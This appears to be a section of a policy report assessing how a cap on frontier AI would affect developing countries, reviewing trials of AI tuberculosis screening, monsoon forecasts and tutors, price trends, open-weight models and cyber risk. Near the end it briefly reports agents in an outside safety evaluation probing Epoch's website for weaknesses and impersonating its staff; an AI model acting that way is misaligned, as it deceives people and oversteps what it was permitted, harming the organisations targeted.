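Software that reads chest X-rays comes closer to replacing a missing expert. It scores each image for how likely the patient is to have tuberculosis, and people with high scores then have their sputum tested in a laboratory. This is predictive AI, far narrower than a language model. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that the software has a sensitivity of 86–91%, meaning it flags about nine in ten people who have the disease. It can run without an internet connection, which matters for rural clinics.

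In a trial in Blantyre, Malawi, MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, randomly assigned 1,462 adults who came to a public clinic with a cough to one of three types of care:

| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and AI-read X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started tuberculosis treatment within 56 days | 5 | 8 | 15 |
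| Median days until treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Started treatment on the day of the visit | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Confirmed tuberculosis still undiagnosed or untreated at day 56 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Extra cost per patient | – | $3.58 | $19.92 |

With AI, patients started treatment at nearly three times the rate of patients under usual care, and much sooner. Faster treatment helps the patient and gives the disease less time to spread. But only 28 people in the trial started treatment, so the confidence interval is wide, from barely any effect to almost eight times the usual-care rate.

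The trial also can't isolate AI's contribution. Patients in the third group had access to an X-ray machine, a radiographer and a prompt laboratory test as well as the software. The software flagged 68% of those it screened, and only about one in 23 of the flagged patients who then took the sputum test had tuberculosis. The software therefore spared about a third of coughing patients a laboratory test, but the test was still needed to identify who had tuberculosis.

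MacPherson and colleagues estimated that the full package had no chance of being cost-effective at a threshold of $1,200 per year of healthy life gained, about three times Malawi's income per person. They point out that the trial ended 56 days after the visit and that some benefits may come later. If so, the package would look more cost-effective over a longer period.

Screening people at home, including those who feel well, costs more for each case found. In *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026) X-rayed 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa and used a later version of the same software. They tested whether a cheap blood test for inflammation could reduce the number of expensive laboratory tests. In the main comparison, the software alone found 69 of the 73 cases at $5,454 each, while the software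 plus the blood test found 60 at $7,486 each.

Since both approaches used AI, the trial doesn't show how many cases health workers would have found without it. Reither and colleagues calculated that giving everyone the laboratory test would have found more cases, at a higher cost per case. AI therefore seems to make this type of screening cheaper, but $5,454 is still several times what an average person in Lesotho earns in a year.

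In *AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding*, Frederick, Kubendiran and colleagues (2025) compared AI screening with conventional screening in five districts of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Their evidence is weaker because districts can differ in ways other than their screening method, and because several authors work for the company that sells the software.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

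Most Indian farmers without irrigation have to guess when the monsoon will arrive. If they sow too early and a dry spell follows, the seedlings die, but waiting too long loses them part of the growing season. India's weather service has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is a poor guide to when the rain will reach other states, where farmers had only short-term forecasts.

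In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent local forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, mostly by text message. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), whose team made the forecasts, explain their method in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*.

The first part is ordinary statistics. The team used decades of rain-gauge records to calculate how likely the monsoon is to start in each week of the season, and updated the odds after each week that passed without it starting. In one region, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the rains start in the week after 26 June, but a farmer who can see that they haven't started yet should put the chance at 42%.

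The team then added rainfall predictions from two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The combined forecast relies more on the AI models for the coming week and more on the historical record for later weeks. Both models are predictive AI, trained on weather data rather than text.

Combining the AI models with the updated historical odds was important because, at the longer lead times, the models alone did no better than a farmer who knew the usual dates and watched the weather. For forecasts one week ahead, the combination had an error score about 15% lower than the historical odds alone. This advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted up to four weeks ahead. In 2025 the monsoon reached Kerala early and then stalled on its way north. The AI forecasts had predicted the stall three weeks ahead, while the press was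 reporting an early monsoon.

According to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), the service cost about 2.7 cents per farmer, including making the forecasts and testing the wording of the messages. That comes to about $1 million for the whole programme. The estimate is not independent, because the commission's staff work at the University of Chicago, which helped run the programme, but the price is plausible for text messages and open-weight models.

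The forecasts reached 38 million farmers, but there is little evidence on what the farmers did with them. In phone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers reported changing their planting decisions, according to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025). Farmers change their plans every year for many reasons, so without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have changed them without the forecasts.

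A randomized trial in the state of Odisha should give a better answer. PxD, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, describes the trial in *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. Farmers in 57 areas got recorded phone calls as well as texts, while those in 61 areas got only texts. Interviewers asked 2,058 of the farmers about planting, costs and harvests. PxD lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, shows that the researchers moved the end date from December 2025 to June 2026. Any results will measure the effect of adding phone calls to texts, which could be small if most farmers read the texts.

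The best evidence that month-ahead forecasts help comes from an earlier trial in Telangana, which used a seasonal forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research rather than the new AI system. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* summarizes it. Researchers gave the forecast to 497 households in 100 villages and compared them with 495 households in 100 other villages. That year's forecast was for an average start to the monsoon, which was good news for farmers who had expected it late and bad news for those who had expected it early:

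| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Farm profit | Non-farm business |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier monsoon than forecast | −22% | −$341 | +42% |
| A later monsoon than forecast | +21% | +$493 | −35% |

Farmers whose expectations matched the forecast didn't change how much they planted. The profit and business figures are imprecise, partly because floods damaged many crops. Food consumption rose by 7% across everyone who got the forecast.

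The farmers who got bad news earned less from their land, but the forecast may still have helped them if they avoided a bad investment and found other work. Similarly, Aitken and colleagues note that a farmer who buys drought-resistant seed after a worrying forecast may harvest less if the drought doesn't come, just as people with fire insurance are poorer in years without a fire. They therefore recommend judging a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions. That works if the forecast is accurate and farmers understand it, but a persuasive forecast that was wrong would also change their decisions.

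In a University of Chicago announcement, the economist Michael Kremer, who worked on the programme, estimated that AI forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. Because the service costs 2.7 cents per farmer, that return requires an average gain of only $2.70 each. The Innovation Commission reviewed four trials of other weather services that found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, so Kremer's estimate is plausible. Another University of Chicago article makes the much stronger claim that early forecasts "nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes". J-PAL's summary of the Telangana trial does not support a gain of that size for farmers in general.

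Messages can also have no effect. In a trial in Maharashtra that the commission reviewed, farmers who got weather and price information by text didn't change what they did. They received up to 100 messages a month and may have stopped reading them.

Farming advice by phone has stronger evidence than the AI forecasts, although it need not involve AI. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomized access to a phone service among 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha. Farmers with access knew more about recommended practices and used more of them, harvested slightly more rice, and were much less likely to lose crops. The benefit was concentrated in areas hit by certain types of bad weather. The Innovation Commission estimates that the average gain in profit was $4.50 to $13 per farmer, and that the yearly cost was under 20 cents per farmer once the service had reached 5 million farmers. Unlike a recorded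 message, a chatbot could answer each farmer's own questions, but it would have to improve on this service to justify any extra cost.

### AI tutors in Sierra Leone and elsewhere

The strongest result for a frontier model comes from mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. Researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Google's AI model Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The students used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, both among the most capable models of the time.

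The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini was set up to guide students rather than solve problems for them, and gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages.

On a test that an outside company wrote and ran, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, because there were only 48 classrooms. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is so large for eight weeks partly because students in those countries usually learn little in a year (about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations by this measure).

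Even in a country with few good teachers, AI helped weaker students less than stronger ones, though weaker students most needed good teaching. Each standard deviation in a student's starting score raised the benefit by 0.2. On that estimate, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a student equally far below average gained only 0.06. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation limited the weaker students' gains.

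Google evaluated its own product, although it registered its analysis plan in advance and left the testing to others. A more important limitation is that the comparison classrooms continued with normal lessons. Their teachers had the same training, but their students had no devices and didn't follow the same lesson structure. Some of the gain may have come from working in pairs or from the novelty of using a tablet. A third group using ordinary maths software in the same way would have shown how much the AI itself added.

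An earlier trial in Nigeria had a similar problem. The World Bank paper *From chalkboards to chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Students gained 0.23 standard deviations in English, and stronger students again gained more. But the comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the programme added hours of supervised study as well as AI.

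Two trials in the United States had less encouraging results. Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away* (2026), studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those without the tutor, which students seldom used. Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), compared sections of the same university course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

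The trials differ in too many ways besides the supply of teachers to show that AI tutors help where teachers are scarce and do little good or cause harm where they are plentiful. In Sierra Leone, teachers built Gemini into the timetable, and 69% of students in those classrooms used it for at least 12 hours. In Tennessee, students hardly used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence about how to get students to use such a tool than about what they learn from it. University students are older and have more chances to let AI do their homework, and a course grade measures something different from an independent maths test. Google is running trials of the same Gemini feature in several countries, which might allow a fairer comparison if the lessons and tests are similar enough.

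### Whether AI helps most where experts are scarcest

None of these trials compared the gains from the same tool in places with many experts and places with few, which a proper test of the argument from scarcity would do. They show that AI can help in poor countries, sometimes considerably, but not that it helps more there than in rich ones.

The argument looks strongest where AI does a job that nobody was doing. AI gave farmers in northern India their only warning that the monsoon would stall, and it gives clinics without a radiologist an X-ray reading within minutes. When AI advised someone who was already doing the job, the result depended heavily on that person. The clinical officers in Nairobi disregarded much of the advice, while the teachers in Sierra Leone planned their lessons around the tool.

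Agweyu and colleagues expect that AI Consult might do more good in clinics with lower standards than Penda's. This is plausible, but the tool works only inside an electronic record system with an internet connection, and the clinics with the weakest care often still use paper. Some places can therefore be too poor to benefit from AI, no matter how few experts they have.

These programmes are also largely untested at scale. In Malawi the researchers employed the radiographers who took the X-rays, and a health ministry copying the programme would have to hire its own. The best-measured gain in learning comes from just 12 schools. India's forecasts had the widest reach, going to tens of millions of people through an ordinary government service, but the evidence on their outcomes is the weakest. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the country's weather service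 has since launched its own AI monsoon model.

No one knows how long the benefits last. The trials in Kenya and Malawi followed patients for 14 and 56 days, and the Sierra Leone students took their final test shortly after the lessons ended. They will probably forget some of what they learned, as students do after most school programmes. Agweyu and colleagues worry that clinicians who rely on AI for years could lose some of their own skill. Patients would then be worse off if the clinic lost the tool than if it had never had it.

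Other benefits could grow with time. The Innovation Commission cites research showing that in parts of India where official monsoon forecasts have been more accurate, farmers invest more when the forecast is favourable. A farmer who has seen only one correct forecast may not yet rely much on the next, so results from a single season could understate the service's value.

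## Which of these gains depend on new frontier models

Under a training cap, the clinical officers in Nairobi would still get a second opinion from AI, and Indian farmers would still get monsoon forecasts. Several of the tools in the trials never relied on a frontier model. Developing countries would therefore lose much under a cap only if future models brought gains that today's models cannot, or brought gains sooner or at a lower price.

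### What small AI can already do

When the World Bank released its report on AI and development in August 2026, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to reap AI's benefits. The bank wants them to adapt small, cheap tools to local conditions instead.

The Bank uses "small AI" to mean models with few enough parameters to run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection, and models that do just one narrow job. It also counts large models in distant data centers if people can reach them by voice call or text message from a basic phone.

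The Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives examples of each. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural extension officers did. In Ghana, students used Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. They gained nearly a full year of learning, for about $5 per student. In a randomized trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often.

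These results differ in what they measure. Nuru's is about diagnosis, and a farmer with a correct diagnosis may still lose the crop. Articles on AI in medicine often have the same weakness. The Bank found that only 0.2% of them measure AI's effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

Much of the visible benefit also comes from AI that a cap on frontier language models would not affect. According to the World Bank, the gains in public services so far result largely from predictive AI. In Bangladesh, for example, AI-based imaging lets clinics screen 40% more patients a day for eye damage from diabetes. Kenya's courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators.

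Citing Gill in support of a cap would be a stretch, though. He was advising governments on what to build and buy, and a country that doesn't need to build a large model can still benefit when someone else builds one. The Bank notes that developers usually adapt small models from larger ones. Under a cap, they could keep adapting existing large models but would not get better ones to start from.

### Electricity, internet and reading

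A stronger argument that a cap would forgo few benefits is that poor countries need other things more than they need better models. Many rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack electricity or a dependable internet connection, and 89% of the region's ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text in 2024, the World Bank reports. Worldwide, 2.2 billion people are offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

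By a rough calculation, connecting more rural schools would raise average scores about twice as much as making an online tutor twice as good. If a tutor raises scores by 0.26 standard deviations, as in Sierra Leone, but works only in the 32% of rural schools with a consistent connection, the average gain across all rural schools is 0.08. A future tutor that was twice as good would add another 0.08, while connecting the remaining schools and giving them the existing tutor would add 0.18.

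The same numbers can also support the objection to restraint. Once every school has an internet connection, the better tutor adds 0.26 instead of 0.08, so a cap forgoes roughly three times as much benefit. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million more people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. If they succeed, a cap that lasts until 2040 could do far more harm there than one that ends in 2030.

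Poor countries' governments also pay nothing to develop better models. The largest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, while an education ministry has to find its own money for cables and solar panels. The cables would do more good, but that is no reason to turn down the models.

Usage figures suggest that poorer countries lack more than power and cables. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. These figures cover only people who were already online, and ChatGPT had a free version. Expensive mobile data, basic phones and limited schooling probably explain some of the difference. But people may also ignore a chatbot because it gives poor answers in their language or about their problems, in which case a better model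 would be part of the remedy.

Across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of small firms use AI chatbots, not far below the quarter that do in the United States. Businesses with computers and trained managers therefore seem to take up today's AI readily in poor countries too, which supports the view that complements like these are the main limit. The evidence is partial because the survey covers only formal firms with at least five workers, whereas more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves.

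### Whether AI would keep getting cheaper

One reply is that a clinic can benefit from frontier research without using a frontier model, because the research makes older abilities cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

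In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) concludes that frontier models are smarter than their predecessors and are rapidly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

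Suppose a phone service for farmers costs 10 cents a query to run and the agriculture ministry can afford only 1 cent. The wait is:

*years = log(current price ÷ affordable price) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)*

Since the price has to fall tenfold, the wait depends only on how fast it falls:

| Yearly fall in price | Years until the service costs 1 cent |
|---|---|
| 13-fold | 0.9 |
| 4.7-fold | 1.5 |
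| 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 1.7-fold | 4.3 |

If a cap slowed the fall from 13-fold to 3-fold a year, farmers would get the service 1.2 years later. If the service would answer 50 million questions a year, 60 million would go unanswered during the delay, and the loss would stop growing once the service began.

The 3-fold figure is an assumption, but past prices give some idea of whether it is reasonable. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It attributes about 3-fold of this to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and distillation, and the rest to cheaper chips and stiffer competition. If algorithmic progress stopped completely, these figures would imply a fall of roughly 1.7- to 3.3-fold a year (5 to 10 divided by 3). Even that might not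 last, because competition can reduce profit margins only so far.

But a cap would not normally stop algorithmic progress. Developers could still train new models below the cap, and a model that does last year's work at lower cost is below it almost by definition. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, only had to match what o3 had already done. Developers could also still use distillation to make today's abilities cheaper, because the best existing models can serve as teachers.

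A ceiling on compute would leave particular room for this. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it calls the figure speculative. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general capability with little more than 1% of the compute, so a ceiling at Grok 4's level would not have prevented it. This is good for users in poor countries, but it also suggests that a fixed limit on compute may not hold capabilities down for long. A ban on training any new large model would be much stricter and could bring prices closer to those in the bottom rows of the table.

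The 13-fold figure also overstates what poor countries stand to lose, because prices fall fastest for new abilities and tools in poor countries mostly rely on older ones. Epoch found that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. If the price of these older abilities would otherwise fall 4.7-fold a year, slowing that to 3-fold would delay the farmers' service by about seven months.

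The price of AI hardly matters for some tools. The model in Nairobi cost 4 cents per patient, and a clinic in Malawi that gets its X-ray software free still has to pay for the machine and the radiographer.

### How closely open-weight models follow

Users can keep the open-weight models they have downloaded, but better ones may depend on progress at the frontier, which open-weight developers have followed with a fairly steady lag. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

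Open-weight models lag further behind on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6–7 months for cyberattack and defence and about 7 months for a visual reasoning test on furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on tests with unpublished questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for a user with an unusual problem.

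If frontier development stopped, open-weight developers would presumably keep improving their models for some months until they caught up. During that time, hospitals in Blantyre would lose nothing, and the models they could use would get closer to those available to hospitals in Boston. They would begin to lose out only after that, when better open models would otherwise have been released.

Open-weight models have already caught up with most of the models used in the field trials. On Epoch's index, a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, the model behind the Nairobi tool, scores 129, while OpenAI's own open-weight model of August 2025 scores 141. The two Gemini models used to teach maths in Sierra Leone score 147 and 153, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. An equal score doesn't guarantee equal skill at teaching fractions or treating a feverish child. Still, a developer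 rebuilding either tool could start from an open-weight model, because a cap couldn't withdraw weights that are already public.

Running an open-weight model requires suitable hardware. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A district hospital might be able to run one of these, but the largest open-weight models need a data center. The world's 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1% of global data-center capacity, according to World Bank figures in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*. Most of their users would have to rent computers abroad to run the largest models.

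Open-weight models could also become scarce even if there is no cap. The World Bank finds that the open share of notable new models has been falling since 2020. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only as an online service. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular bases for local adaptation, did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. If more companies do this, poor countries could lose much of the benefit of frontier progress even as that progress continues.

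### Yoruba, Hausa and other languages with little text online

AI companies train their models mostly on text in a few languages. The World Bank found that AI handles questions about public services better in English-speaking countries, even after allowing for income. A farmer who speaks only Hausa may therefore get a worse answer than an English speaker with the same question.

Stronger models have narrowed this gap before. In 2024, OpenAI published its new o1 model's results on a general-knowledge exam that translators had put into 14 languages. The older GPT-4o scored about 62% in Yoruba and 89% in English, while o1 scored about 75% and 92%. The Yoruba score rose by far more points, although the share of wrong answers fell by roughly a third in both languages. This improvement didn't require anyone to build a model specifically for Yoruba. However, a multiple-choice exam is an easier test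 of language than a phone call from someone describing a sick goat.

Local developers can also improve performance by training on local data. SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Latam-GPT in Latin America build on existing open models, and the Bank reports that SEA-LION and models like it sometimes do better in local languages than the largest global ones. Lelapa AI, an African company, trained its InkubaLM model from scratch in five African languages. All of this work could continue under a cap on frontier models. But the local models only sometimes do better than the global ones, and a better base model would probably also produce a better SEA-LION.

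Local data would also fix problems that have little to do with language. A medical AI in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from rich countries. A British tool for assessing suspected COVID-19 did much worse on data from Vietnam, where patients differed in age and other characteristics. A tool for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because their clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. A more capable general model might handle some of these differences better if someone described them to it, but people would still have to notice them first.

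Speech could matter even more than text because so many children cannot read. Recording and transcribing Hausa speakers would be worth doing with or without a cap. A model that understands spoken Hausa need not be near the frontier in anything else, so a sensibly drawn cap would allow it.

### Agents that could do a whole job

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. Most tools in the field trials gave people advice that they then had to act on. In Kenya, an assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners about stock, customers and marketing, but the World Bank reports that it helped only businesses that were already doing well. Their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow and carrying it out. An agent that did the bookkeeping and ordered the stock itself would require less of the owner.

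This is a serious challenge to the argument from complements. If a strong enough agent can do the work of skilled people, better AI would relieve one of the shortages that now limit its usefulness. It might do the planning and paperwork for a district health office with three trained staff, though it would not bring electricity to a village.

Poor places may even need stronger agents than rich ones do. Suppose an agent handles 95 of every 100 cases correctly and a supervising expert catches four of its five mistakes. Errors then harm one patient in 100, compared with five in a clinic that has no expert. To be as safe there, the agent would have to get 99 cases right on its own. A cap might therefore stop progress when agents are reliable enough for Boston but not for the places with the worst shortages of doctors.

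Today's agents have not reached that point. In a November 2026 test summarized in its *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Much of the paperwork in a health office is easier than research at Epoch, so today's agents may still be useful there. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. These models would remain available under a cap, and people would keep finding new uses for them.

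Even without a cap, cost would keep the best new agents out of poor countries for a while. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were getting bigger and doing more reasoning. If an expert agent costs $10 per case and a health ministry can pay 10 cents, the price would reach that level in 1.8 years if it fell 13-fold a year, or in 4.2 years if it fell 3-fold a year. Rich countries would use the agent in the meantime, so they would be the first to lose out under a cap.

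A cap that allowed expert agents would be hard to write, because the ability to work alone for days on difficult problems is a large part of what worries supporters of restraint. In October 2026, agents in an outside safety evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. A cap that held back the agents its designers feared would probably also hold back the agent for the district health office.

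### New drugs and crops

The shortage of complements matters least for scientific discoveries. A vaccine that researchers in Boston found with a frontier model can benefit a child who lives more than 50 kilometres from the nearest computer. The vaccine still needs a refrigerator and a nurse, but many villages without internet access already have vaccination days. Farmers can likewise plant a better seed without knowing how it was bred.

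It is unclear how much these gains depend on new frontier models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a large language model, and in 2022 the company made more than 200 million of its predictions freely available. Work on specialized systems like it could continue under a cap on general models. But the cap would hold back more capable general models, which could do other parts of the research, such as choosing which experiment to run next.

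Discovering a medicine is also only the first step in getting it to patients. The World Bank points out that a company using AI to find new medicines may run short of capacity for human trials. Scientists created the first malaria vaccine in 1987, but the World Health Organization did not recommend it for wide use until 2021. Once a new treatment is available, rich countries often get it first. Combination therapy for HIV greatly improved survival there from 1996, but ten years later most Africans who needed it still did not have it.

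A cap could still do harm despite these long waits. If each promising drug goes straight into trials, finding it two years later means patients in Malawi get it two years later, however long the trials and the wait for supplies take. But if there are already more good candidates than trials can test, finding another one sooner changes little. Which case is closer to the truth probably varies by disease.

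The World Health Organization estimates that malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children. If a vaccine could prevent half of these deaths, and stronger AI made it available a year sooner, that would save 300,000 lives. Even a one-in-ten chance of this would save 30,000 lives on average, which is hard to match with better advice by text message. Rich countries have almost no malaria, so poor countries would bear nearly all of the loss if that vaccine were delayed.

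Drug companies have long spent much more on diseases whose patients can pay, so they may use AI on obesity and cancer first. But if AI makes research cheap enough, foundations and public laboratories could take on diseases that are unprofitable now. Field trials can't settle which will happen.

### What a cap would leave, delay or remove

The answers below assume a ten-year worldwide cap near the late-2026 frontier that allows new models below it. Pacing would delay the gains that a cap would remove. The case that developing countries would lose more than leading states rests mainly on expert agents and scientific discoveries, for which there is the least evidence.

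| Gain | Effect of a cap | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in use | Leaves them, though companies can still withdraw closed models | Very sure |
| Cheaper tools | Leaves most of the fall in price, but may delay some services by months or a year or two | Fairly sure, unless the cap also bars new models below the ceiling |
| Better local languages | Leaves gains from local data and delays those that need stronger general models | Unsure, because most of the evidence comes from exams and older models |
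| Expert agents | Leaves today's agents and removes more reliable ones while the cap lasts | Fairly sure of the effect, very unsure how much poor countries would have gained |
| Scientific discoveries | Delays some and may remove others, while specialized systems continue | Very unsure, with the largest possible loss of life |

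## The harms that restraint would spare poorer countries

A limit on AI could delay a vaccine for Malawi and still leave Malawians better off, if it also prevented a bad enough disaster. For any country:

*net cost of a limit = forgone benefit − (fall in the chance of a harm × size of the harm)*

A country gains from a limit on AI if the harms it avoids outweigh the benefits it forgoes. Poor countries could therefore forgo more than rich ones and still lose less overall, provided the limit spares them much more harm.

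### The same accident in a country with weaker defences

In 2010 an earthquake killed about 500 people in Chile. A far weaker one in Haiti the same year killed tens of thousands, by even the lowest estimates, because its buildings were fragile and its rescue services small. If AI accidents follow the same pattern, poor countries have their own reason to want restraint:

1. Stronger AI makes accidents and attacks more likely or more damaging everywhere, including in countries that had no part in building it.
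2. Poor countries have fewer people and institutions to prevent such harm, contain it and recover from it.
3. The same accident or attack therefore does more damage there, relative to population or income.
4. Restraint lowers the risk, so it spares poor countries more.

The UN relied on much of this reasoning when it co-hosted an AI safety summit with Barbados in Bridgetown in November 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that a couple of places may develop the models but "the risk can travel anywhere", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He added that many countries can't test models built elsewhere or prepare for a cyberattack. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which contain attacks and restore systems, while low-income countries have six.

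Rich countries have roughly twice as many people, so the gap per person is about 40 to 1. They also have much more to defend. Their combined GDP is more than 100 times as large, so low-income countries have at least as many teams relative to GDP. But even a small economy needs one working team, and World Bank experts quoted in Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* say that only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional one.

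Spending figures also have to be compared with income. MEA Tech Watch, a trade publication, puts cybersecurity spending at about $1 per person in India and Mexico and $30 in the United States and Canada. Average income in India is about a thirtieth of the American level, so India spends a similar share of its income, while Mexico spends a much smaller share. Still, a bank in Mumbai can't buy security software for a thirtieth of what a bank in New York pays.

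Banks are an obvious target for cyberattacks. *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, cites World Bank figures on countries' cyber capacity. Capacity is weak in 77% of the emerging and developing economies with the highest financial-sector risks, and relatively weak in 12% of high-income countries. The 77% covers only the riskiest group, so the gap between all developing countries and all rich ones may be smaller.

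The World Bank also warns that frontier AI shortens the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it. This could do the most harm to organizations that are slow to install fixes. Suppose a bank in a rich country installs a security fix within 7 days and a bank in a poor country takes 90. If attackers need 60 days to exploit the flaw, the richer bank is already protected by then, while the poorer one is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' preparation to 2 days, the richer bank is exposed for 5 days and the poorer one for 88.

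Past cyberattacks only partly support the idea that poor countries suffer more. Hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware crippled its tax and customs systems. But ransomware also made British hospitals cancel some 19,000 appointments in 2017, a disruption that a clinic with paper records would have avoided.

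Pandemics, which some people fear AI could help start, also affect poorer countries unevenly. Peru, with few intensive-care beds, had one of the world's highest death rates from COVID-19. Most African countries seem to have had lower death rates than Europe, mainly because their people are younger, though they also left more deaths uncounted. Weak safety nets made the economic damage harder to bear in poorer countries. According to the IMF, rich governments had put about 12% of GDP into extra spending and tax relief by late 2021, compared with about 3% for low-income governments.

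MEA Tech Watch reports an estimate that a developing country could raise its GDP per person by 1.5% by moving from the quarter of countries with the most cyber incidents to the quarter with the fewest. If AI pushed a country the other way, the loss would be nearly four times the 0.4% of GDP that the IMF's African Department expects sub-Saharan Africa to gain from AI under present conditions, but smaller than the 2.7% in the IMF's high case for low-income countries. The 1.5% estimate is somewhat doubtful, because countries with few incidents probably differ from the others in many ways that also affect income.

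A critic of restraint can accept that poor countries are vulnerable and still say the remedy is to build up their defences. The World Bank's *Trust by design* (2026) lists new national response teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic, and an upgraded one in Rwanda. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants AI companies to pay if one of their agents hacks a Barbadian bank, and wants governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. These measures don't require slower AI development, but they do take time, and a delay of a few months is too short to train many defenders.

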